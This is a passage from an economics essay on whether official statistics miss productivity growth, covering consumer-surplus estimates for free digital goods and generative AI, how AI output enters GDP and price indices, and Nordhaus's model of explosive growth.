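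Bounfour and colleagues see the recent rebound in American productivity as consistent with their result, since earlier investment should by now be raising measured output. If they are right, the rebound is poor evidence of faster technological change, because official TFP growth is higher than true TFP growth in the later part of a J-curve.

### How much of the slowdown could be hidden

Most of the possible corrections can be compared with the slowdown in the growth of output per hour, which is 1.82 percentage points a year. Correcting for internet access, online shopping, globalisation and fracking offsets 0.18 points in total. Correcting for the rise in growth missed through creative destruction offsets another 0.17, in the main estimate by Aghion and colleagues. Counting the leisure value of free services as output offsets 0.3, assuming that there was none before 2004. Together these make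 0.65 points, a little over a third of the slowdown. Including the corrections for hardware, software and other intangibles, which go the other way, reduces the total to about 0.34 points, less than a fifth.

On the more generous total, hidden investment would have to account for the other 1.17 points. That would require the American error to have been close to zero during the computer boom and then, for ten years, to have averaged not far below the peak that Bounfour and colleagues found. The error would have to have been even larger to turn the slowdown into an acceleration.

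The years from 1995 to 2004 are a demanding standard, however. Byrne and colleagues think the boom was a one-off, in which retailers and manufacturers used computers to reorganise their supply chains and then ran out of easy gains. But productivity grew no faster in the decade after 2004, when smartphones and social networks arrived, than in the more ordinary years before the boom. Published growth in output per hour was 1.50 percent a year in 1978–95 and 1.44 percent in 2004–14. Correcting for hardware, software and other intangibles raises these figures to 1.80 and 1.62 percent.

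## What users would pay for new and free goods

Free online services could offset part of the productivity slowdown after 2004, but only if we count their value to users as output. Because no market price measures that value, economists estimate it from how sales respond to prices, how much time people spend on a service, or how much money they would accept to give it up. The estimates are often large, but earlier inventions such as television and running water also brought benefits that GDP left out.

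### The reservation price

In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed filling in the missing earlier price of a new good with its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. Shoppers are in the same position whether a good doesn't exist or costs too much for anyone to buy. Its arrival is therefore equivalent to a fall in price from the reservation price to the actual price.

Suppose a new tea costs $8 a box. Nobody would buy it at $12, and each dollar off the price attracts ten more buyers, so 40 people buy a box at $8. The keenest buyer would have paid almost $12 and gains nearly $4, while the last one gains almost nothing. The consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve and above the price, which here is a triangle:

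½ × ($12 − $8) × 40 = $80.

GDP includes the $320 that buyers spend on the tea but not the $80.

The result depends on how many people would buy at prices nobody has charged. At $8, a 1 percent price rise reduces sales by 2 percent. If that held at every price, ten people would still buy the tea at $16, and sales would never reach zero. The surplus would then be $320, four times as much, although the two demand curves are almost identical near $8.

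### A new breakfast cereal

In *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (1996), the MIT economist Jerry Hausman applied Hicks's idea to a breakfast cereal, Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. General Mills, which already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios, introduced the cereal in 1989. Hausman used weekly sales data from several cities to estimate how sales of each cereal responded to its own price and to its rivals' prices.

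The estimated reservation price was $7.14, about twice the average price of $3.48. The consumer surplus was $78 million a year, or 31 cents per American. When Hausman assumed that a 1 percent price increase reduces sales by the same percentage at every price, the surplus was about three times as large. He rejected that version because it treats every cereal as an equally close substitute for every other.

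Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal sales. Hausman reasoned that if their reservation prices were also twice their actual prices, the consumer price index for cereal was about 25 percent too high. A new brand also lets its maker charge more for similar brands it already sells, and allowing for this reduced the error to 20 percent. These errors built up over about ten years, so they amount to roughly 2 percent a year.

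Even that estimate is probably too high, because Hausman's rough calculation counts the full gap between the reservation price and the actual price as each buyer's gain. In the tea example, this would give a surplus of $160 instead of $80. With a straight demand curve, buyers gain half the gap on average, which would lower the bias for cereal to about 1 percent a year.

Timothy Bresnahan, in a comment printed with Hausman's paper, accepted that the demand curve was flexible enough but doubted that Hausman had estimated its slope correctly. Hausman needed price changes caused by costs rather than by a cereal's popularity, and he used prices in other cities to find them. This method works only if a cereal never becomes more popular in many cities at once. A national advertising campaign could raise both sales and prices everywhere. Shoppers would then seem less sensitive to price than they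 are, and the estimated surplus would be too large.

Bresnahan also noted that Hausman held rival companies' prices fixed, although rivals typically cut prices when a new product arrives. Allowing for those cuts would raise the estimated gain to shoppers, while Bresnahan's other objection would lower it.

### Mobile phones

Mobile phones had no close substitute when they went on sale in the United States in 1983. About 55 million were in use by the end of 1997, but the consumer price index included them only from 1998. The index had taken even longer to add cars. Hausman (1997) estimated that mobile phones gave consumers a surplus of about $50 billion a year, roughly 0.7 percent of GDP at the time.

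The official price index for telecommunications services rose by 1.0 percent a year between 1988 and 1996. In an early version of Hausman's *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI* (1999), the index falls by 1.3 percent a year once it includes mobile phones, which implies a bias of 2.3 percentage points a year. The published version lowers the estimate to between 0.8 and 1.9 points. If telecommunications take 2 percent of household spending, even a bias of 2.3 points lowers measured growth in consumption by less than 0.05 points a year.

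### Time as a price

Economists can't estimate demand for free services from sales revenue, but they can use the time people spend on them. In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006), Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow treated an hour's wage as the price of an hour online, since people could have spent that hour working. Highly paid people face a higher price, so comparing their time online with other people's shows how demand responds to price.

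In 2004 Americans devoted about 0.2 percent of their spending to internet access but around 10 percent of their leisure time to being online. Goolsbee and Klenow put the consumer surplus from the internet at about 2 percent of full income, which includes the value of leisure time, or several thousand dollars a year per user. The largest estimate that Syverson compared with the productivity slowdown also relied on the value of time.

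Valuing users' time at their wage probably overstates what it is worth. Many employees can't choose to work an extra paid hour, and someone who reads the news at a bus stop gives up no earnings. The method would also assign a large value to any popular pastime, including watching television.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) took a more direct approach in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, offering people money to give up a service. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) used the results to extend GDP to include the benefits of new and free goods.

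Their main experiment involved 2,885 American Facebook users from an online panel, selected and weighted to resemble the population. Each chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a payment, which the researchers set at random to one of twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choices of one in every 200 and checked for 30 days that those of them who had agreed to leave stayed off Facebook.

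The median value of Facebook to its users was $42.17 a month (95 percent confidence interval: $32.53 to $54.47), or about $506 a year. Multiplying by 202 million American users gives $102 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP in 2017. Facebook did not exist in 2003, so adding this sum to GDP in 2017 but not in 2003 raises growth over the period by 0.05 percentage points a year.

A second method uses a reservation price for Facebook in 2003 and gives 0.11 points in the researchers' preferred version. The table shows how much the result depends on the reservation price chosen.

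| Treatment of Facebook | Real growth in 2003–17, % a year |
|---|---|
| Left out, as in GDP | 1.83 |
| Median value added to income | 1.87 |
| Reservation price of $780 a year | 1.84 |
| Reservation price of $2,152 a year | 1.91 |
| Reservation price of $8,126 a year | 2.20 |

The table uses compound growth rates, so the differences are slightly smaller than the 0.05 and 0.11 points above, which are simple averages. The lowest reservation price applies Hausman's finding for cereal, that people stop buying at about twice the actual value. The other two come from fitting a straight line to the answers, first without the offers of $1 and $1,000 and then with them. The same experiment therefore supports adding between 0.01 and 0.37 points a year to growth. More than a fifth of users refused even $1,000 for a month, so nobody knows where their demand would reach zero.

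The same researchers asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the lowest sum they would accept to have their phone cameras taped over for a month. The estimated median was €68, with a confidence interval of €34 to €137. Applying the median to 12 million Dutch smartphone users adds 0.21 percentage points a year to growth between 2008 and 2017 for cameras, whereas the paper's abstract gives 0.63 points for smartphones.

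Students take a lot of pictures, so they may value their cameras more than other people do. More fundamentally, the calculation treats the entire value of phone cameras in 2017 as new, although many people already owned digital or film cameras in 2008. Those older cameras were also worth more to their owners than they cost, so only the improvement over them should count towards growth.

### Why the values may not add up

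Someone who quits Facebook alone loses touch with friends who stay. If everyone quit together, the friends could move to another service, so the loss to society could be much smaller than the sum of individual valuations. Leonardo Bursztyn and co-authors tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students wanted roughly $50 to quit TikTok or Instagram by themselves for four weeks. On average, however, they would have paid to have everyone at their university quit, including themselves, so by that measure the two services had a negative surplus.

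Valuations made one service at a time also can't be added together reliably. MIT Sloan reports that the median valuations in the 2019 study were $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. These total $29,592, close to the median personal income in the United States at the time. The answers were hypothetical, and people usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for.

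Adding up what people would accept to give up each good separately can understate or overstate the value of the goods together. Someone with two messaging apps might give up either one for $5 but want $100 to lose both, so adding the separate answers gives $10 and understates the loss. Someone who uses a phone's camera only to post on Instagram might want $50 to lose either one and still only $50 to lose both, so adding the answers doubles the true loss. To estimate the value of digital goods as a whole, researchers would have to ask people about losing all of them at once.

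### Generative AI

Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for four leading suppliers. The estimate appeared in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Collis sets out the calculation in a presentation, multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month.

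*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger surveys, with 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The researchers asked whether people would give up all AI tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. Unlike in the Facebook experiment, nobody actually had to give up the tools. The last row of the table is calculated from the medians.

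| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, $ a month | 98.00 | 124.50 |
| Median value per user, $ a month | 3.39 | 11.48 |
| Users, millions | 98.8 | 115.3 |
| Total surplus from the average, $ billion a year | 116 | 172 |
| Total surplus from the median, $ billion a year | 4 | 16 |

The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. The average also depends on the largest offer. The researchers capped each user's value at $500 a month, although 12 percent of users refused that much. If 10 percent of users would also refuse $1,000, raising the cap to that amount would add $50 to the average and increase the total by 40 percent.

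The $172 billion estimate for generative AI is not comparable with the $102 billion estimate for Facebook, which uses the median. On that basis, generative AI was worth $16 billion a year in March 2026, less than a sixth as much as Facebook. The median user wanted $42 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016–17 but only $11 to give up every AI tool in 2026, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

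Some of the surplus from AI may also already be in GDP. Nearly half of the users in the March survey used AI for work. If it helps them produce more, GDP includes the extra output, and adding the full surplus would count that output twice.

Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that a third survey, in July 2026, estimated the surplus at $183 billion, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The increase of $67 billion is about 0.2 percent of American GDP, so including it in GDP would have raised growth that year by about 0.2 percentage points. The increase between the first two surveys, calculated from medians, was only about 0.04 percent of GDP. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the latest growth came from new users. As adoption approaches its limit, further growth in surplus will depend on existing users valuing AI more.

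### A fair comparison with earlier inventions

To test for acceleration, we would need estimates of how much new goods added to consumer surplus each year, as a share of GDP, both now and in the past. The estimates would have to use the same method throughout and subtract the value of whatever the new goods replaced. They would also have to cover every important new good, because comparing a few famous ones from each period could show acceleration or not, depending on which were chosen.

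Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they have no estimates of how consumers valued the introduction of radio or television. Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik have measured free media consistently back to 1929, but they value it by what it costs to provide rather than what it is worth to its audience.

A rough calculation for television suggests how large the missing past benefits could be. Facebook's median value of $506 a year for about 240 hours of use comes to $2.11 an hour, about a tenth of a $20 hourly wage. American adults watched roughly ten hours of television a week in 1965, when the average wage was about $2.60 an hour. If an hour of television was also worth a tenth of an hour's wage, each adult got about $135 a year from it. For 120 million adults, that is $16 billion, or 2.2 percent of GDP. Spread over the twenty years in which television reached most homes,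 this benefit would have added about 0.11 percentage points a year to growth, twice as much as the same method gives for Facebook.

Nobody knows whether an hour of each was equally valuable, and television also replaced some radio and cinema. A fairer modern equivalent would be all leisure time online, which could be worth at least as much as television. Valuing today's free services while counting earlier ones as zero would make growth appear to accelerate even if their true contribution had not changed.

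Gains in health are easier to compare, because life expectancy is measured in years in every period. In the United States it rose by about 21 years between 1900 and 1950 and by about 9 years between 1950 and 2000. If a year of life is worth the same multiple of annual income in both periods, the earlier gain was more than twice as valuable relative to income. Clean water, vaccines and, in the 1940s, antibiotics contributed to the earlier gain. The difference would be smaller if people value extra years more as they become richer, or if we give less weight to preventing infant deaths, which accounts for much of the early improvement.

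The estimated benefits of longer lives are far larger than those of digital services. In *The Health of Nations* (2003), Nordhaus concluded that longer lives over the twentieth century were worth about as much to Americans as the growth in all other consumption. That amounts to roughly 2 percentage points a year, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for Facebook.

Running water and electric light are harder to value. People today would demand enormous sums to give up running water, partly because modern homes and cities depend on it. It would be better to compare the rents of similar homes with and without running water from when it was still spreading. But the difference in rent measures only what running water was worth to tenants who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of home, and most people who had it probably valued it more.

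A large surplus from digital goods could still offset the slowdown in measured growth if earlier inventions had produced much less. A service as valuable as Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 points to growth, so making up the 1.2-point slowdown after 1970 would take 11 to 24 new services of that value every fourteen years, even if television, antibiotics and everything else introduced before 1970 had produced no surplus.

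## Measuring the output of AI

Free use of chatbots, like free use of Facebook, adds little to GDP. But businesses buy most AI services, and the national accounts include what they pay. Dividing those payments into price and quantity is harder. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than almost any price statisticians have had to track, and one attempt to correct for this decline implies that American AI output grew 24-fold in 2024.

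### Where AI appears in GDP

The American national accounts have no separate entry for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) use invented examples in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* to show how the accounts record it. In the first, a phone company pays $100 for customer service software with AI built in. This counts as investment and adds $100 to GDP. In the second, the phone company does the research and writes the software itself, and both the research and the software count as investment.

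In the third example, a software firm pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and writes a program that it sells for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI company contributes $25 and the software firm $75. The $25 pays for an input, so adding it to the $100 would count it twice. If the code generator makes the firm's programmers faster, the gain appears in the firm's profits, where nobody can separate it from gains that have other causes.

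The table extends this to the other ways in which AI enters the accounts.

| Activity | Treatment in GDP | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping data centres | Investment, less imported equipment | Prices of AI chips and servers |
| Training models and writing AI software in-house | Investment, valued mostly at cost | Improvements that don't raise costs |
| Households' subscriptions | Consumption | Better models at the same price |
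| Firms' subscriptions and metered access | Input, which cancels out of the total | Which industries use AI, and how much |
| Sales of AI services abroad | Exports | Better models at the same price |
| Free use | No household consumption | Nearly all of the value to users |

Imports explain why the investment boom has added less to GDP than the spending figures suggest. But the finished data centres produce services, mostly for sale. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that those sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. Part of the boom's contribution to GDP may therefore still be to come, even if AI does not raise productivity elsewhere in the economy.

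### What the statistics miss

Few people who use AI pay for it. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million weekly users, in figures from around May 2025. Statistical agencies also don't collect data on which AI services firms buy. Surveys usually ask whether a firm uses AI, so a company that tried a chatbot once can count the same as one that runs its whole claims department on AI.

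Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam power. If statisticians had tracked the flow of goods between industries at the time, they would have seen more steam engines going into cotton mills and more cotton coming out. They wouldn't have seen the factory system, which changed how people worked. Such data could also miss an insurer reorganising its work around AI, because the insurer may go on buying and selling the same things.

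This gap matters less for measuring total growth than for explaining it. If AI lets the insurer process more claims with the same staff, GDP includes the extra output even though no table attributes it to AI. GDP misses the gain when the final product is hard to measure. Statisticians often value public services by what they cost, so a tax office that uses AI to do the same work with fewer staff appears to produce less. Measured output can fall in private services too. If a chatbot correctly tells patients they don't need to see a doctor, the health system records fewer appointments.

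The other large gap is in price data. *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that BEA has no price data specific to AI products and relies on indices for broader categories. Those indices can even move in the wrong direction. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because developers have added AI features. To the extent that buyers are paying for those features, the index records an improvement in quality as inflation.

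The 2025 System of National Accounts, a new international standard, addresses some of these problems. It lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset, valued at what it cost to produce. It also clarifies that a software licence lasting a year or more is an asset of the firm that buys it, even if the software runs in someone else's data centre.

The length of a contract can therefore change GDP. If the software firm in the third example had bought a one-year licence for $25, the licence would count as investment, and GDP would rise by $125 instead of $100. A general shift from monthly to yearly contracts would raise measured output even if nobody used more AI.

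The standard leaves out payment per use, the usual way of buying AI. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, argue that such payments are rent for computers and models that the user doesn't own. In their view, the accounts place too much AI capital in the industries that supply it and too little in the industries that use it. The two errors roughly cancel in the national total, but they distort comparisons between industries, including those economists use to look for AI's effect on productivity.

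### Estimating AI output from electricity

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) starts from the electricity that American data centres use rather than from company accounts. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

Korinek and McKelvey first convert electricity into hours of use for the mix of chips in operation, then multiply each type's hours by its hourly rental price. Suppose a data centre uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. The electricity would keep 100,000 chips running all year. At $2 an hour, they would provide $1.75 billion worth of computing.

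By this method, American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Much of this is imputed rent, because companies such as Google own their chips. Computing capacity grew faster than spending, since newer chips do more work per dollar. A separate estimate based on worldwide chip sales is broadly similar after adjustment for its wider coverage.

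Korinek and McKelvey then assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference, or running finished models for users. For inference, they build a price index from data by Mert Demirer and co-authors on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many developers' models. For each group of models with similar scores on standard tests, the data give the cheapest price every week. Comparing prices only within a group holds performance fixed, much as a matched comparison tracks the price of the same tin of soup.

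The price of a token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, fell by about 97 percent a year at fixed performance, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens after a year. But models had also begun to write longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens on test questions each year as the year before. A dollar therefore bought only 35/2.2, or about 16, times as many answers, so the price of an answer fell by 94 percent.

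Training needs a different adjustment. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere had estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds each year. Korinek and McKelvey multiply the growth in computing capacity by this gain in efficiency.

| | 2024 as a multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 2.45 |
| Computing capacity | 3.1 |
| Inference, adjusted for quality | 39 |
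| Training and research, adjusted for quality | 8.8 |
| All AI output, adjusted for quality | 24 |

The results for 2025 are almost the same. Most of the 39-fold growth in inference comes from the price index, since spending accounts for a factor of only 2.45.

### Why AI can look as large as the whole economy

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine all the data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services to it. In 2025 the island would have produced $164 billion of services and $110 billion of training and research. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour leaves an AI GDP of $251 billion, roughly the revenue of American passenger airlines.

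Adjusted for quality, AI GDP was 744 times as large in 2025 as in 2023. Its 2023 value was $42 billion, so its 2025 value was $31 trillion in 2023 prices, about the size of the US economy.

The figure counts each dollar of AI GDP in 2025 as $124, roughly what the same services would have cost two years earlier. It doesn't mean that AI produces as much as everyone else combined, because nobody would have bought the services at those prices. People use so much AI because it has become cheap, and many of the new uses are worth only slightly more than their present cost.

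Any product whose price falls far enough gives a similar result. British use of artificial light per head rose 6,500-fold between 1800 and 2000, while income per head rose 15-fold. Suppose people spent 1 percent of their income on light in 1800. At 1800 prices, the light people used in 2000 would have cost 65 times the income of 1800, or more than four times the income of 2000.

Using 2025 prices reverses the distortion. AI GDP is then $251 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of the economy, but only $0.34 billion in 2023, when companies spent $37 billion on computing alone. The growth rate is the same with either year's prices. The $31 trillion figure depends entirely on the choice of 2023 as the reference year, and adding it to the output of the rest of the economy would be a mistake.

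### How much growth could be missing?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the improvement in AI had passed directly into final output, it would have added 2 percentage points to American economic growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present these figures as an upper bound, but a bias of that size in measured growth would exceed any that economists have found for earlier technologies. Nearly all of it would count as acceleration, because the bias would have been close to zero a few years ago.

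A short calculation reproduces the figure for 2024. AI GDP rose from $41.9 billion in 2023 to $102.5 billion in 2024, and its quality-adjusted volume grew by 2,600 percent, to 27 times its 2023 level. Total American GDP rose from about $28 trillion to about $29 trillion over the same period.

At 2023 prices, AI made up 0.15 percent of the economy and grew by 26 times its initial size, so its contribution was

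0.15 × 26 = 3.9 percentage points.

At 2024 prices, output rose from $3.8 billion in 2023 to $102.5 billion in 2024, a 27-fold increase. The gain of $98.7 billion is 0.3 percent of a $29 trillion economy.

BEA's usual formula, a compromise between the two, gives about 2.1 points, which matches Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. The same calculation gives about 5 points for 2025, somewhat above their figure of 4.

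In the Bureau's example of apples and oranges, the two sets of prices gave growth of 20 and 6 percent, and a compromise between them seemed reasonable. In the AI calculation, one answer is more than ten times the other. Using old prices overstates the gain because every extra use of AI is counted at what it would have cost before, while using new prices understates it because every use is counted at the later, lower cost. The compromise works well when prices change moderately, but here the price of AI output fell by 91 percent in one year.

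Measuring growth over shorter periods reduces the problem. If AI output grew and its price fell at a steady rate during 2024, the price fell by about 18 percent a month. Prices at the start and end of each month are then fairly close, so the choice between them matters much less. Applying the Bureau's formula to each month and linking the results gives a contribution of about 0.8 points.

| Method | AI's contribution to US growth in 2024, points |
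|---|---|
| 2023 prices | 3.9 |
| 2024 prices | 0.3 |
| Bureau's formula, one yearly step | 2.1 |
| Bureau's formula, twelve monthly steps | 0.8 |

The monthly result is lower because much of the extra output came late in the year, when AI was already cheap. A single yearly step values that output partly at the higher 2023 prices. The monthly method fits the facts better, and it cuts the upper bound by more than half using the same AI data.

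Official figures would still include some of the 0.8 points. AI spending rose by $61 billion, or about 0.2 percent of GDP, and statistics could record that rise even without any quality adjustment. On these assumptions, the growth bias from AI would have been about 0.6 points in 2024.

### Doubts about the data

Even the estimate of 0.6 points assumes that AI is as valuable as its test scores suggest. The price index treats two models with the same scores as equivalent, but a small new model that matches an older, larger one on tests may do worse on messy business tasks. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They add that people often use an unnecessarily powerful model for a simple task, so further improvement is worth little to them.

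The index also relies on the cheapest model in each group. Customers who stay with a familiar supplier, or who can't send confidential data to an unknown one, pay more and may have seen smaller price cuts. On the other hand, the index omits the value of new abilities when they first appear, because a group of models with record scores has no earlier price and enters the index only in the month after its launch. Those new abilities may be worth more than lower prices for old tasks.

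The starting value of AI output is also doubtful. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost of the computing, which gives American revenue of $164 billion in 2025. Bontadini and colleagues put actual revenue from AI software and services at about $72 billion worldwide. The electricity method also counts free use and companies' use of their own models, which explains part of the difference. Another part may come from the assumption that half of all computing goes to inference, which is supported only by anecdotal evidence. AI's estimated contribution to growth is roughly proportional to its starting share of the economy, so halving the value of AI output would roughly halve the contribution.

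Falling profit margins could also distort the growth rate. Suppose an answer costs an AI company $1 to produce and sells for $2. A year later, both the cost and the price are 50 cents. A company that spends $100 on computing each year now produces 200 answers instead of 100, so its output has doubled. But the price has fallen by three-quarters, so dividing the unchanged spending by a price index makes output appear to quadruple. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, which is compatible with stable margins but doesn't rule out higher margins in the past.

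Firms buy most AI services as inputs, as they do microprocessors. Correcting the measured price of an input changes GDP only if the buyer's own product is better than the statistics show, and nobody knows how much improvements in AI have raised the quality of legal advice, software or advertising.

Training is an exception because it counts as investment, which is part of final output. Calculated in monthly steps, its contribution in 2024 is about 0.2 points, of which perhaps 0.1 is the rise in spending that ordinary statistics could capture. Counting the rest would raise GDP growth slightly, but it would also raise the growth of capital, so TFP growth would rise by less. It could also overstate the value of the models, since a model trained with a third of the computing isn't necessarily a more valuable product.

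Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that these errors materially affect headline figures today. They argue that statisticians should prepare for a time when AI replaces workers across the economy and AI prices stop falling so fast.

### A slower price index

Bontadini and colleagues presented a very different price index at a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research conference. They regard the best AI systems as a form of capital and wanted to know what firms pay for their services. They collected the launch prices of 21 models that five developers released between March 2023 and March 2026, then fitted a trend to 19 of them.

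The price per token fell by 24.5 percent a year. Dividing each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an annual decline of 38.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 14 to 56 percent. The adjusted decline is still far slower than the 94 percent in Korinek and McKelvey's index.

The two indices apply to different customers. Someone satisfied with the best model of 2023 could soon get the same performance from a much cheaper one, and the fixed-performance index captures that saving. A firm that always bought the newest leading model got a better product but a smaller price cut, as the list price fell from $45 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $21 for a leading model three years later. Bontadini and colleagues left out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that cost $1.37, because they saw its price as an unusual attempt to enter the market. That model would have especially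 interested customers looking for the cheapest adequate option.

The quality adjustment is hard to interpret because the Epoch index has no natural zero. When a score rises from 130 to 150 at an unchanged price, dividing the price by the score implies that capability has become 13 percent cheaper. Epoch AI could have scored the same two models at 1,030 and 1,050, and the implied price fall would have been 2 percent. The value of the improvement to a business could be much larger or smaller than either figure.

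Despite these problems, the slower index is useful for showing how much depends on the deflator. If the price of all AI output fell by 38.5 percent a year, and official indices showed no fall, the missing growth is roughly AI's share of the economy times the error in its price. Using Korinek and McKelvey's values, the average share was about 0.25 percent in 2024 and 0.6 percent in 2025:

2024: 0.25% × 38.5 = 0.1 percentage points

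2025: 0.6% × 38.5 = 0.2 percentage points.

These estimates are still high in one respect, because they treat all AI output as final. They imply a bias of about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points so far, but it would roughly double each year if AI's share of the economy kept growing at the same pace and the error in its price stayed the same.

### Proposals for separate AI accounts

BEA could track AI through a satellite account, a separate set of tables that follows the rules of GDP but groups activities by theme. In its account for the digital economy, for example, digital goods and services made up 10 percent of American GDP in 2022. In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year.

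AI is difficult to isolate in existing data. Highfill and colleagues point out that BEA's detailed tables list three types of blade for powered circular saws but have no product category that contains only AI. Statisticians would have to estimate AI's share of chips, software and research from company reports or commercial data, and new government surveys would take years to set up. Statisticians would also have to decide what to count as part of the AI economy, for example whether to include the building that houses an AI data centre.

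Researchers outside government already make similar estimates for investment. Epoch AI counts spending on data centre construction, computer spending above the earlier trend, and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. These figures measure how much companies are building, but not how much useful work the equipment does.

BEA's economists have also looked for AI's effects indirectly, by comparing industries. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), their main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the evidence is weaker when they change their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

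Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes measuring the use of AI instead of its production. AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, and they could report the totals by industry and region without identifying anyone. Statisticians would convert images and other outputs into a common unit. An index of these totals would be much quicker to produce than a satellite account, and it would show how heavily each industry uses AI, which yes-or-no surveys can't.

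But tokens are a poor measure of output. Answers are getting 2.2 times as long each year, so the index would more than double annually even if people asked the same number of questions and learned nothing more from the replies. It would fall if developers gave equally good answers in fewer words. The proposal is therefore better for finding out where firms use AI than for estimating how much AI adds to growth.

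Bontadini and colleagues suggest measuring prices separately for different kinds of software. Existing indices could continue to cover ordinary programs. Where a supplier sells the same program with and without AI features, statisticians could track the difference in price, although this would miss improvements in the features themselves. For AI agents, the completed task is a more promising unit, because some suppliers charge for each one. Salesforce, a business software company, charges a fixed price per conversation for an AI customer service agent.

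The price of a completed task resembles Nordhaus's price of an hour of light. It doesn't depend on how many tokens a model uses or how well it scores on a test, and economists can compare it with what a person would charge for the same work. But a conversation that leaves a customer's problem unsolved isn't the same work as one that solves it, and if an employee has to check the result, the price should include the cost of checking. Statisticians could start collecting such prices for a few common tasks, such as resolving a billing complaint or translating a contract, well before they have a complete set of AI accounts.

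## What the evidence implies for explosive growth

AI output has multiplied every year since 2023 with little effect on total growth, because AI still accounts for a small part of spending. For the whole economy to grow by 20 or 30 percent a year, AI would have to do most of the work in it. In economists' models of how that could happen, whether growth explodes depends mainly on how easily machines can replace people. Past prices and incomes offer some evidence on this.

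### Nordhaus's model

The simplest model comes from Nordhaus, in the 2017 paper that also extended his series on computing costs. He divides the inputs to production into information capital, such as computers and software, and labour, which stands for everything else. Output is

Y = F(A × K, L),

where K is the amount of information capital, A is its productivity and L is labour. People save a constant fraction s of output and invest it in more capital. Growth is then

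growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L,

where α is capital's share of income.

As technology improves, computing gets cheaper and firms use more of it. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is exactly one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, α stays constant, and growth settles at

growth of L + α × growth of A ÷ (1 − α).

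If the capital share is 40 percent, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the workforce stays constant, growth comes to a steady 6.7 percent a year.

If the elasticity is below one, capital's share of income falls towards zero and output per worker eventually stops growing, however much computers improve.

If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises towards 100 percent. Labour stops limiting production, output becomes proportional to A × K, and

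growth of Y = growth of A + s × (Y ÷ K).

Better technology keeps raising Y ÷ K, the output from each unit of capital, so the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose people save 20 percent of output, A grows by 10 percent a year and Y ÷ K starts at 0.4. Output grows at 18 percent a year at first. Ten years later, Y ÷ K is about 1.04 and output grows at about 31 percent a year.

Nordhaus simulated this case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth stays moderate for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages eventually grow rapidly too, by 200 percent in year 80, although workers by then receive only a tiny share of income.

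Technology in the simulation improves at a constant 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving input makes up a growing share of production. Steady technological progress in the past therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth later.

### Six tests of the model

Nordhaus looked for six signs that explosive growth was approaching in American data up to about 2014. He defined the "singularity" as growth above 20 percent a year. The table adds later figures where they exist.

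| Sign | Nordhaus's result | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: close to one | Most estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s | TFP growth of 1.0% a year in 2019–25 |
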